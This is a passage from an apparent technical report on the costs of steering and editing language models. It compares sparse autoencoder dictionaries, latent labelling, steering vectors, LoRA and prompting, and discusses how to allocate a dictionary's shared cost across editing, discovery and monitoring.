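| Training the SAE that is kept | $4.5\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, 195 chip-hours | $390 |
| Training the other four | $1.8\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, 780 chip-hours | $1,560 |
| Labelling the latents and scoring the labels | 131,072 latents | $780 |
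| Checking each latent's output score | about $10^{16}$ FLOPs | under $1 |
| Total | | about $6,170 |

The training run that a paper would normally report is about 6% of the total. The last row assumes the output score of Arad and colleagues, which needs one short pass of the model per latent. This takes so little compute that there is no good reason to publish a dictionary without the scores.

Storage is the largest cost here, although Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. That is plausible for a company with its own hard drives, but at the rental prices assumed in the table, a month of storage costs more than a second pass. Researchers who know all five settings in advance can avoid the storage cost by training the five SAEs side by side on activations as the model produces them. Lieberum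 and colleagues accept that this case favours generating activations during training, but they wanted to be able to retrain whenever they liked.

### Checking the estimate against the whole suite

Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 if each sparsity level counts separately. Lieberum and colleagues put the compute used to produce the suite at over 20% of what it took to train GPT-3. GPT-3 needed about $3.1\times10^{23}$ FLOPs, so the suite took at least $6.3\times10^{22}$ FLOPs. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the figure as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. That model has 9 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens, so 15% of its training compute is about $6.5\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, which is consistent with the GPT-3 comparison.

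Each of the 400 SAEs exists at about five sparsity levels, so the right divisor is about 2,000. Dividing the total by 2,000 gives $3\times10^{19}$ FLOPs per SAE, slightly less than the training compute in the worked example, as expected when many of the SAEs are smaller. Dividing by 400 would ignore the sparsity levels and give $1.6\times10^{20}$, more than three times the worked example.

Applying $6PD$ to every size in the release gives a stricter check. At five sparsity levels per size, the final runs alone add up to about $6\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, nearly all of the published total. That leaves little room for failed runs or for the sweeps that Lieberum and colleagues used to choose their settings. Five levels is only an average, so this check isn't conclusive, but it would be safer to treat the published figure as a minimum.

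The computation needed per SAE also depends heavily on what else the researchers train. Generating activations takes about three quarters of the computation for a single SAE with no sweep, but only one or two per cent for the whole suite, because one pass of the model produces activations for every layer.

### Larger suites and cheaper training

Google DeepMind's newer suite, *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), is considerably bigger than the first. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and training over a trillion parameters. That parameter count is hard to compare with the "hundreds of billions" announced for the first suite. Going by the sizes in its release, the first suite has about 0.2 trillion parameters if each SAE counts once and 1.1 trillion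 if every sparsity level counts. A parameter count also isn't enough to determine the compute, which depends on the number of training tokens as well.

Part of the growth comes from dictionaries that span several layers. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of one of the model's MLP blocks (the parts that process each token separately) instead of rebuilding its own input. A cross-layer transcoder does this for many layers at once, and each latent can write to every later layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that a naive implementation needs computation that grows with the square of the number of layers. They skipped inactive latents, so the computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and they started training from the weights of finished single-layer dictionaries. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders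 only for the two smallest models. They also saved compute on the SAEs for chat models by starting from copies of the base models' SAEs.

Some smaller projects have published their GPU time. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports training cross-layer transcoders in about 41 H100-hours for GPT-2 and 141 for Llama 3.2 1B, but the Llama run used only 307 million tokens, a twenty-sixth of the number used to train the Gemma Scope SAE. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports about 800 hours on B200 GPUs for its transcoders, including debugging. A total that includes debugging is closer to the true upfront cost than the time of one successful run, and more papers should report it.

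Low-precision arithmetic can make training cheaper without changing the number of FLOPs. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post by chanind-goodfire from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports experiments in which 16-bit weights and an 8-bit optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter) cut memory use to 45% of the baseline and made each step 1.41 times as fast. If the same speed-up applied to all five training runs in the table, it would save about $570 of the $6,170, since the other costs would not change.

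Low precision also caused errors that the standard benchmarks missed. On the unusually large activations at the start of every text, the low-precision SAE's error was 23 times that of the full-precision one. Rounding up or down at random in the optimizer reduced this to about twice the error and made each step only 1.6% slower. With some further changes, an SAE with a million latents could train on a single H100, but this was demonstrated for only 200 steps. At the same speed, training on 8 billion tokens would take about 18 days.

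At the low end, some SAE researchers estimate that it costs about a dollar to train six SAEs of about 16,000 latents each on 200 million tokens from the smallest Gemma 2 model. The formula gives about $1.6\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, or roughly an hour on an H100, so a dollar or two is plausible. Such a run is long enough to test a new SAE design, but a dictionary for editing has to contain the concepts that operators will ask for, and many of those are rare.

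### Why rare concepts need large dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues measured how rare a concept can be before a dictionary is likely to lack a latent for it. They took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), estimated how often each occurs in the training text, and looked for a matching latent in their three SAEs. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents, meaning those that activate at least once in a large sample of text. The biggest SAE had 34 million latents, but 65% were dead, which left about 12 million. It would probably lack a latent for a concept that appears much less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once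 in a billion tokens.

The model may know the concepts that are missing from the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. Combinations of latents may still express the other boroughs, just as latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. But an operator who has to find and balance a combination has to do more work on each edit, which removes part of the reason for having a dictionary.

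The operator pays to train all 34 million latents but can use only the 12 million that aren't dead, so each usable latent costs nearly three times as much as it would if none were dead. In the SAE with a million latents, only about 2% were dead.

Finding concepts 100 times rarer than those in the Gemma Scope SAE would take 100 times as many latents, which multiplies the training compute by 100. If each new concept must also appear in the training text as often as the old ones did, the SAE needs 100 times as much text, and the compute rises by a factor of 10,000 in total, to $4.5\times10^{23}$ FLOPs. That is about as much as Google used to train Gemma 2 9B. This estimate may be too high, since Lieberum and colleagues only doubled the text, from 8 to 16 billion tokens, when they went from 131,072 latents to a million. With no extra text, the larger SAE would take $4.5\times10^{21}$ FLOPs. The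 true figure is probably between the two. Templeton and colleagues expect that finding every concept at every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training the underlying model did.

The upfront cost therefore rises with the rarity of the concepts the dictionary has to cover. An operator whose edits involve both common and rare concepts may do best with a modest dictionary for the common ones and a steering vector or LoRA for the rest. The operator could also train a small additional SAE on text from one subject, such as medicine, to learn what the general SAE fails to reconstruct there. This takes far less compute than training a larger general SAE, but the operator has to know the subject in advance, and each new subject adds another upfront cost.

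### What labels cost

A person can't label millions of latents, so a language model describes each one from texts that activate it, as on Neuronpedia. A model then tests each description by using it to predict which other texts activate the latent. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents this way would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

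Most of the saving came from simpler scoring. The older method, simulation, makes a model predict the latent's activity at every token, while the newer ones only ask whether a text, or a highlighted part of it, fits the description. These were the prices per million latents:

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the labels | $160 | $3,400 |
| Scoring them with a newer method | $125 | $2,540 |
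| Scoring them by simulation | $4,700 | $96,000 |

Writing and scoring the labels for the 131,072 latents in the worked example costs about $780 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $37 with GPT-4o mini. Scoring by simulation with Claude would cost about $12,600, twice as much as everything else in the example combined. Labeling the more than 30 million latents of Gemma Scope and scoring the labels with the cheaper method would cost about $180,000 with Claude and $8,600 with GPT-4o mini. Prices and models have changed since 2024, so an evaluator should recalculate with current ones.

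A cheap label can fail to describe the effects of changing a latent, which an operator needs to know before editing. EleutherAI describes a latent in Pythia, a family of small open models, that was active on punctuation and on words such as prepositions. Llama 3 found no pattern in the texts. It identified the latent as promoting female pronouns only when given the words the latent made more likely ("her", "she", "herself"). An operator who wanted to edit the model's use of female pronouns would not have found this latent through a label based on activating texts alone. A later paper by the same group, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adds a score for how well a description fits the effects of changing the latent.

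An operator making only a few edits can skip labeling the features and search for the relevant ones with example prompts, as Templeton and colleagues mostly did. The search then counts toward the per-edit cost.

### Whether a trained dictionary is worth its cost

Training a dictionary is worth the compute only if it gives better edits than a substitute that needs less. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with SAEs whose parts were wholly or partly random. In one of their tests, RAVEL, they change one fact about a subject and check that other facts stay the same. For example, they start with "Paris is in France" and copy the values of some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages success on both counts.

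| Dictionary | Editing score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 |
| Directions trained but kept near a random start | 0.73 |
| Random, fixed encoder | 0.63 |
| Random, fixed directions | 0.57 to 0.62 |

The partly random dictionary, whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions, did as well as the trained one. This is a bad result for SAEs, but it doesn't show that training is unnecessary, because the partly random dictionary still had plenty of room to learn. A direction within that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to its starting direction, whereas a purely random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 to a given concept. When the directions were completely fixed, the score fell by 0.10 to 0.15, which is a better measure of what training them achieves.

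The substitute doesn't save training time either, since every version took about twelve hours to train. RAVEL also uses examples to learn which latents to copy, so part of the success may come from that selection rather than from the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

Their experiment with artificial data is more worrying for anyone considering a dictionary. They built activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, and trained four types of SAE on the activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, normally a respectable score. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions recovered were common ones, which fits what Templeton and colleagues found about rare concepts. A good reconstruction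 score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the concepts on an operator's list.

### The model's own neurons

Each neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, so the neurons already form a dictionary that needs no training. Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, found random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet much less interpretable than random SAE latents. In late 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski partly challenged this view in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They found that neurons in Gemma 3 4B do respond to unrelated things across their full range of activity, but that their strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of trained transcoder latents.

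To use neurons as a dictionary, Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron as two entries, one for each sign, and kept only the most active entries for each token. With a small learned correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than trained transcoders did, although they were worse at reconstructing the activations. They also matched or beat transcoders on all eight models in a test of how well single entries detect a concept. In late layers, more than half of all transcoder activity came from latents that nearly copied a neuron, so training such a transcoder partly relearns directions the model already had.

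Making the dictionary 32 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of latents that reappeared in another training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of different sizes, each from more than one random start. About 9,800 of 32,000 latents had a close match in the other run, compared with 22,000 of a million. The unmatched latents may still be useful for an edit, but an operator can't count on finding them in the next dictionary.

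Neurons did much worse on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether the best entry was really most active on that phrase. This was true of 76% of the transcoder latents and almost none of the neurons. In early layers, few transcoder latents resembled a neuron. Nor can an operator buy a bigger neuron dictionary, because the model's design fixes the number of neurons. (Models that divide their MLP blocks into many experts have more neurons, and one of these, Gemma 4 26B, matched 20% of the phrases.)

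These experiments mainly test prediction and detection, and the AxBench results give good reason not to assume that an entry that detects a concept can also produce it. An evaluator can test whether neurons work as well as SAE entries for a given list of edits by adding neurons to the comparison as another method. Using neurons requires labels and checks, but no stored activations or training run. If the neurons make the same edits equally well, training the SAE had no benefit for that list.

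## Measuring the cost of making and running each edit

Making one edit to a small model costs only a few cents in computation, but published figures leave out much of the cost. Wu and colleagues put the cost of ReFT-r1, the best steering vector in AxBench, at about $0.008 per concept. That figure covers only one step. An operator has to get examples, train the edit or find a latent, choose a steering factor, check the result, and try again if the edit fails.

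### Data and training

The $0.008 appears to cover only the training text. Each example cost Wu and colleagues less than $0.00006, so the 144 examples for a concept cost at most $0.0086. Their appendices list OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o-mini ($0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written) but no price for GPU time.

The text for one more concept costs slightly less than that. The training set for 500 concepts has 36,216 examples, with 72 for each concept and 216 shared by all of them. Gemma itself writes the shared examples, which don't contain the concept. The 72 examples for a new concept cost $0.006 if GPT-4o-mini reads about 170 tokens and writes about 100 for each. An operator may need fewer than 72, since ReFT-r1's scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of examples.

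To add the GPU time, suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour. At peak speed, it would take less than a second to perform the 666 trillion FLOPs that Sun and colleagues estimated for one vector. But ReFT-r1 trains on batches of six short texts, which are too small to use the GPU efficiently. At a tenth of peak speed, training would take about seven seconds and cost $0.004, so leaving out the GPU time made little difference. LoRA trains only on the 72 examples that contain the concept but goes through them 24 times, which costs about $0.012. A difference-in-means vector needs a single pass over the examples, which costs less than $0.001.

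Tuning the training settings can cost far more than the final training. For ReFT-r1 on the smaller Gemma model, Wu and colleagues list three batch sizes, four learning rates, four training lengths and two values for each of two penalty settings, or 192 combinations. If they tried every combination on their ten tuning concepts, they made 1,920 runs, most of them longer than the final training runs. This tuning would take about 14 times as much compute as training the 500 vectors for one task, and would cost roughly $27. The operator tunes only once, so this belongs in the upfront cost $F$. Methods that seem to have no upfront cost therefore have a small one, unless someone else has already found good settings.

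### Finding a latent

An SAE edit needs no training, and in AxBench it needs no search either, because the concepts are latent labels. If the concepts come from an independent list, the operator has to find a matching latent for each one. Searching the labels takes almost no compute. Running labelled examples through the model and the SAE to see which latents respond also takes little compute, but the operator has to buy the examples, so the SAE edit no longer saves money on data.

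Jørgensen and Hansen tried 19 activity thresholds for every pair of latent and forum tag, but one such search covers all the tags, so most of the computation is also done upfront. They set the other parameters by hand, starting with sensible values and repeatedly adjusting them after inspecting the resulting labels. Their figure of 24 hours on an H100 node doesn't include the time they spent on this manual tuning.

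### Choosing the steering factor

AxBench's 14 steering factors and ten instructions give 140 replies for each concept. GPT-4o-mini gives each reply three marks, each in a separate call, so one concept takes 420 calls. It has to explain each mark before giving it, because Wu and colleagues found this made the marks much better. If each call uses 350 input tokens (a little over 200 for instructions, plus the reply) and 80 output tokens, it costs $0.0001, and the 420 calls cost $0.042.

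This is about five times the $0.008 cost of making the vector. It would be higher than that cost however short the explanations were, since reading the prompts and replies alone costs $0.022.

AxBench runs all 14 factors on the five test instructions too, but an operator needs to test only the chosen factor. That reduces the number of replies from 140 to 75, and judging them costs $0.023. Judging would cost $0.45 with a judge 20 times as expensive, which was roughly the price ratio of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o mini in EleutherAI's labelling estimates.

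The table combines the steps for one AxBench concept on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with an assumed four seconds of GPU time per round of replies. It leaves out human labour, the upfront tuning and the SAE itself.

| Step | Prompting | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Difference-in-means | SAE latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting data (or writing the prompt) | under $0.001 | $0.006 | $0.006 | $0.006 | none |
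| Training or averaging | none | $0.012 | $0.004 | under $0.001 | none |
| Choosing the steering factor | none | none | $0.023 | $0.023 | $0.023 |
| Checking five replies | $0.004 | $0.004 | $0.004 | $0.004 | $0.004 |
| Total | $0.004 | $0.022 | $0.037 | $0.033 | $0.027 |

By these figures, an SAE edit costs more than a LoRA edit even if the dictionary is free, because LoRA has no steering factor to choose in AxBench. This probably wouldn't hold for a large model, because training costs grow with model size while the cost of the judge stays the same. At 70 billion parameters, LoRA's training would cost about $0.32.

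### Failed attempts and human time

The steps an operator repeats after a failed edit depend on the method. With an SAE, the operator tries another latent and chooses a steering factor again, so three attempts cost about $0.08. With LoRA, the operator can reuse the examples and change the learning rate, or buy better examples if the old ones were the problem.

Some failures are predictable enough that the operator shouldn't retry with the same method. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts at many strengths. Difference-in-means vectors succeeded in 21 to 30% of attempts at mid-level concepts, such as asking a clarifying question, but in only 9 to 12% of attempts at formatting concepts, such as writing in capitals. For formatting edits, an instruction in the prompt is the obvious first thing to try.

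Human labour can easily exceed all of these costs. At $60 an hour, one minute of an engineer's time costs $1, or 27 times the total for ReFT-r1 in the table. If an engineer spends five minutes reading the texts that activate a few candidate latents, that adds $5 of labour to an edit whose computation costs three cents.

Papers rarely report how much time people spend on each edit. For example, *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) describes a manual search for steering layers and strengths on ten extra examples. The researchers wanted the fewest layers and the smallest effective strength that kept the text natural, and someone had to read the text to judge that. An evaluator should log the minutes people spend on each edit for every method, including time spent writing prompts and reviewing LoRA's training data. If an automatic judge replaces the reader, the evaluator should count the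 cost of running it and the wages of the people who check a sample of its scores.

### Making the search shorter

AxBench fixes the layer for each edit in advance, but an operator may also have to search for the layer. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, started with 22 layers and five factors, or 110 combinations for each behaviour. Testing AxBench's 14 factors on five instructions at each of 22 layers would take 1,540 replies, which would cost $0.46 to judge.

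Hundia and colleagues cut the search by ranking the layers before steering. At each layer, they project the training activations onto the steering vector and measure how far apart the examples with and without the behaviour lie:

$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}(P^+) - \text{mean}(P^-)|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{var}(P^+) + \text{var}(P^-)\right)}}$$

$P^+$ and $P^-$ are the projected positions of the two groups. The operator already has the activations from making the vector, so ranking the layers needs no further passes of the model. On multiple-choice questions, steering only at the highest-ranked layer required testing five combinations and recovered a median of 83% of the gain from the full search. Testing the top three layers and using the best one required 15 combinations and recovered 97%. When the model wrote free text, the top three recovered a median of 90 to 100%, depending on which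 tokens supplied the training activations.

Some cases were worse than the medians. For hallucination on Gemma 2 9B, the full search raised accuracy from 0.32 to 0.96, but the top three layers reached only 0.76. Each multiple-choice test had 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but this 20-point gap is too large to be noise.

Fan and colleagues shorten the search for the steering factor with a classifier, SteerBoost. It uses the model's activations over the first few tokens of a reply to predict whether the steering will be too weak, successful or too strong. The operator then generates full replies only for the most promising factors. This method found a successful factor about 98% as often as trying all 45, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

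But SteerBoost has an upfront cost unless the published version works for the operator's model. Fan and colleagues built it from 1.4 million judged replies, the same number that 10,000 AxBench searches would produce. SteerBoost also searches separately for each combination of concept and user request, so an operator who did that in production would repeat the search at every use. This would turn a per-edit cost into a much larger running cost.

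*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives an upper limit on useful strengths, beyond which the output degenerates. This limit narrows the search for a good strength but doesn't remove the need for one. The useful range also has to be found again for each model and method. In Fan and colleagues' tests, vectors from a linear classifier needed strengths about 20 times as large as difference-in-means vectors did on two of the models.

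Searching also uses up test data. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used 132 scenarios to choose the strength and layers, which left 132 for the final evaluation. If people have to write and label the scenarios, the half used for searching may cost more than the computation.

### Equal tuning budgets

A worse method can look better if it gets more attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steering vector works at 20% of randomly chosen settings and a prompt works for 50% of edits. If the vector gets five independent attempts and the prompt gets one, the vector succeeds $1 - 0.8^5 = 67\%$ of the time and appears to be the better method. If the operator also tried five prompts, prompting might well do better. AxBench has this imbalance, but prompting still won.

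A good remedy is to report performance for every budget. Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, estimate the expected best score after $n$ random trials from a single set of recorded trials:

$$\hat{E}[V_n] = \sum_v v\left(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right)$$

Here $\hat{P}(V \le v)$ is the share of recorded trials that scored $v$ or less, and the bracketed term is the chance that the best of $n$ trials scores exactly $v$. In one of their examples, a simple logistic regression beat a neural network for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network did better with larger budgets. A paper that reported only the best result after 50 trials would not have shown readers who can run only five that logistic regression does better at that budget.

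*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that the formula underestimates the best score because it can count the same trial twice. If two recorded trials scored 0 and 1, the formula gives 0.75 for a budget of two, although the better trial scored 1. The paper derives an unbiased version. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) adds that estimates from too few trials can contradict one another without warning, and it provides confidence bands for the whole curve. Both problems matter for steering, where an evaluator may have only 14 factors per concept. The curve also assumes random trials, so the evaluator should draw the factors in random order rather than from weakest to strongest.

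AlgoPerf, a benchmark for the algorithms that train neural networks, has stricter rules. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced it with the requirement that every entry account for the tuning it needs. In the first competition, which Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, entrants could choose between two sets of rules:

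- With external tuning, the organisers draw five settings from a search space that the entrant has fixed in advance, and they count the fastest successful run. They repeat this five times and take the median, so one lucky draw can't decide the score.
- With self-tuning, the entrant gets no outside search. The algorithm may adjust its own settings during training, but the time this takes counts towards its score.

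In the later results of *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026), the ranking of training algorithms changed with the number of trials. With five or fewer trials, DiLoCo had the best expected score because only 1% of its settings failed badly. NAdamW and Muon failed at about 70% of their settings but overtook DiLoCo with more trials. When each of the nine training tasks got its own settings, Muon averaged 1.97 on a measure of speed and NAdamW averaged 1.51. With one setting for all nine tasks, Muon fell to 0.93 and NAdamW to 0.99.

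The same reversal could happen between an editing method that needs a new strength for every concept and one that works with a single default. To compare quality, an evaluator can equalise the search budgets or plot the whole curve. To compare costs, the self-tuning rule is better. It lets operators search as much as they like, as long as they count the search in the per-edit cost $e$. Fourteen prompts, each tested on the same five instructions, would take as much judging as 14 steering factors.

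### What a prompt costs at every use

A prompt takes the least work to make of any edit, but it adds tokens to every request. In *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu (2025), also the first author of AxBench, argues that this hardly matters and that papers on steering vectors are too quick to claim an efficiency advantage. Wu counts the extra computation for each token the model generates, since attention must also cover the prompt's tokens.

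The conclusion is right for that part of the work, but the numbers need correcting. For a 50-token prompt in a context of 16,384 tokens, the text of the note gives an overhead of 0.0001% and its table gives 0.008%. The calculation also uses the dimensions of one attention head, while a model of the size it describes has dozens. A standard layer of width $H$ takes about $24H^2$ FLOPs per token for its weight matrices, plus $4H$ for each earlier token that attention looks at. A prompt of $x$ tokens in a context of $C$ tokens therefore adds

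$$\frac{4Hx}{24H^2 + 4HC} = \frac{x}{6H + C}.$$

With $H = 4096$, the 50-token prompt adds 0.12%. A 400-token prompt in a short, 512-token context still adds only 1.6%.

Most of the added computation comes from processing the prompt before generation starts, which the note omits. Suppose a user sends 300 tokens and the model generates 200. Adding a 100-token prompt raises the total from 500 to 600 tokens, which takes 20% more computation. At GPT-4o-mini's price for input tokens, the added prompt would cost an extra $0.15 over 10,000 requests, about four times the cost of making a ReFT-r1 vector.

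Caching removes most of this. The server reads the prompt once, stores the intermediate results that attention needs (the keys and values), and reuses them for every request that begins with exactly the same text. Then only the 0.4% for looking back at the prompt remains. The stored results take up memory, however. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, 100 tokens take about 52 MB at 16-bit precision, so a thousand different cached prompts would need 52 GB. (Many newer models store fewer keys and values and need less.)

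### Adapters, vectors and SAEs in use

The next table compares the methods on the same model and 500-token request, assuming rank-8 LoRA matrices throughout the model and an SAE with 131,072 latents.

| Edit | Extra computation | Memory for each edit |
|---|---|---|
| 100-token prompt, not cached | 20% | negligible |
| 100-token prompt, cached | 0.4% | 52 MB |
| LoRA merged into the weights | none | 14 GB |
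| LoRA kept separate | 0.3% | 40 MB |
| Steering vector | under 0.001% | 8 KB |
| SAE, computing one latent | under 0.001% | 16 KB |
| SAE, running the whole encoder | 8% | 8 KB, plus 1.1 GB shared |
| SAE, running encoder and decoder in full | 17% | negligible, plus 2.1 GB shared |

Merging a LoRA adapter produces a separate copy of the model for each edit. This is sensible for one edit that applies to every user, but wasteful for a thousand edits that each serve a few customers. Keeping the adapter's matrices separate adds little arithmetic, but the GPU must perform many small multiplications, so an operator should measure the delay as well as the FLOPs. LoReFT, in its usual form, adds no computation while the model generates its response, because it changes only the hidden representations of the prompt's tokens.

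The computation an SAE edit needs depends on how the operator implements it. To clamp one latent (fix its value), Jørgensen and Hansen run the full encoder and decoder on every token. This adds 17% more computation in the example, nearly as much as an uncached prompt adds. Where the SAE type allows it, computing only the chosen latent gives the same edit with almost no extra computation. With a TopK SAE, the encoder adds 8% in the example. With a million latents, the encoder alone would add about two thirds.

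Wu and colleagues avoided the encoder by adding the latent's direction to the activations at a fixed strength, as with a steering vector. This also scored higher in their tests, at 0.165 on average compared with about 0.09 for clamping. An operator using this method needs the SAE only to find the direction and does not have to run it on the server that answers users.

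## Dividing a dictionary's cost among its users, purposes and lifetime

If one company trains the $6,170 dictionary from the worked example and uses it for 100 edits, the dictionary adds $61.70 to the cost of each edit. If the company can download the same dictionary, it adds nothing. The computation for one edit to a small model costs only a few cents, so which of these figures applies affects the cost per edit far more than any difference in training or tuning. The dictionary's cost per edit also depends on what else the company uses it for and how long it stays usable.

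### Who paid for the training

A comparison should count a cost only if the decision can still change it. Money that can't be recovered is a sunk cost, which is the same whichever method the operator picks. Lieberum and colleagues have already spent the money on Gemma Scope, so $F$ is about zero for a Gemma 2 user. A laboratory with a new model can still decide not to train a dictionary, so it should count the full cost. Once it has trained one, it should ignore that cost when picking a method for the next edit. It should still count the cost of a new dictionary when deciding whether to train one for its next model.

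A funder considering another public suite should divide its whole cost by the number of edits all users will make. If Gemma Scope's users made 100,000 edits in total (an invented number), the suite's compute would come to about $6\times10^{17}$ FLOPs per edit, nearly a thousand times what Sun and colleagues estimate for training one steering vector. But Lieberum and colleagues released the suite mainly for interpretability and safety research, so assigning all of its compute to edits would overstate the compute per edit.

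The user of a free dictionary has to accept the layers, sizes and model that Google chose. If someone stays with Gemma 2, a model from 2024, only because it has free SAEs, having to use a weaker model is a disadvantage of that choice.

The same accounting applies to prompting, which works well because developers finetune their models to follow instructions, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. That training is already done for the user of a finished chat model, so it counts against prompting only for someone who finetunes a model purely to make prompts work.

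An evaluator who ignores the cost of training Gemma Scope but counts the cost of instruction tuning against prompting is using two different rules. For a laboratory, it is fair to count the full cost of an SAE and none of the cost of instruction tuning, because the laboratory can sell a chatbot without the SAE but needs instruction tuning anyway. Whether to count instruction tuning hardly matters in AxBench, since every method there edits an instruction-tuned model and relies on it to answer the user's request.

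A published comparison should state the full upfront cost and who bore it, because readers who need a new dictionary can't recover a figure the paper left out. Readers with a free dictionary can set $F$ to zero.

### Costs that serve several purposes

A company that trains a dictionary for editing can also use it to look for unexpected concepts in the model or to monitor incoming requests for signs of misuse. Dropping one of these uses would barely reduce the cost of training. Accountants call this a joint cost, and no calculation can show how much of it editing caused.

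Dams that serve several purposes raise the same problem. In *Cost Allocations*, a presentation for the US Army Corps of Engineers, Fredericks divides the cost of a $15 million dam among flood control, water supply and recreation. Without flood control the dam would cost $12 million, so flood control has a separable cost of $3 million. The other two purposes have separable costs of $2 million each, which leaves $8 million of joint costs. The method charges each purpose at least its separable cost and at most the value of its benefits or the cost of its cheapest alternative, whichever is lower. It divides the joint costs in proportion to the gap between each purpose's two limits.

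| $ million | Flood control | Water supply | Recreation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable cost (the minimum) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Gap | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Share of the joint cost | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total charge | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers prefers this method but also accepts division by use, and it bases the choice on "informed judgment", according to its policy pamphlet *EP 1165-2-1* (1999). Loughlin (1977) compared this method with two other accepted methods in *The efficiency and equity of cost allocation methods for multipurpose water projects* and found that only this one met all three criteria of efficiency.

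In an example with invented figures, a dictionary costs $6,000 and has no separable costs. The company's 400 edits would cost $2,000 more by the next best method than with the dictionary. Without the dictionary, finding unknown concepts would cost $7,500 and monitoring would cost $500. Monitoring accounts for 90% of the tokens that pass through the SAE, while editing and finding unknown concepts account for 5% each.

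| Rule | Editing | Discovery | Monitoring | Charge per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By use | $300 | $300 | $5,400 | $0.75 |
| By the cost of the next best method | $1,200 | $4,500 | $300 | $3.00 |
| Wholly to discovery | $0 | $6,000 | $0 | $0.00 |
| Wholly to editing | $6,000 | $0 | $0 | $15.00 |

The dictionary saves $5 per edit, so editing with it looks worthwhile under every rule except the last. Use is easy to measure, but dividing the cost according to use charges the monitoring team $5,400 for a job it could do by itself for $500. This fails the "subsidy-free" test, which requires that no group pay more than it would cost to meet its own needs. *Cost Allocation for Inertia and Frequency Response Ancillary Services* (2023) applies this test to electricity markets.

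The company should charge the dictionary's full cost to discovery if it would have trained the dictionary for discovery anyway. Editing then costs only what it adds, such as the output scores. If no single job would justify the dictionary, the company should compare the dictionary's price with the $10,000 that all three jobs would cost without it, whichever rule it uses to divide the bill.

Editing may also need a larger dictionary than the other jobs, because operators ask for rare concepts. The Shapley value, another way to divide a joint cost, can account for this. It charges each purpose the average amount it adds to the cost when the purposes are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) explains that it is the only rule that meets four natural conditions, one of which is that a purpose that never adds to the cost is charged nothing.

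Suppose monitoring needs a $300 dictionary, discovery a $6,000 one and editing a $9,000 one, and a larger dictionary can do everything a smaller one can. The first $300 is split equally among all three purposes, the next $5,700 is split equally between discovery and editing, and the last $3,000 is assigned to editing alone. Editing's share is $5,950, about two thirds of the $9,000 total.

### Whether other uses can pay for an editing dictionary

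In the $6,000 example, the dictionary is worth training only because discovery would be so expensive without it. If discovery without a dictionary cost $2,500 instead of $7,500, all three jobs would cost $5,000 and the company shouldn't train one. The case for editing with SAEs can therefore depend on how good they are at other jobs, such as discovery.

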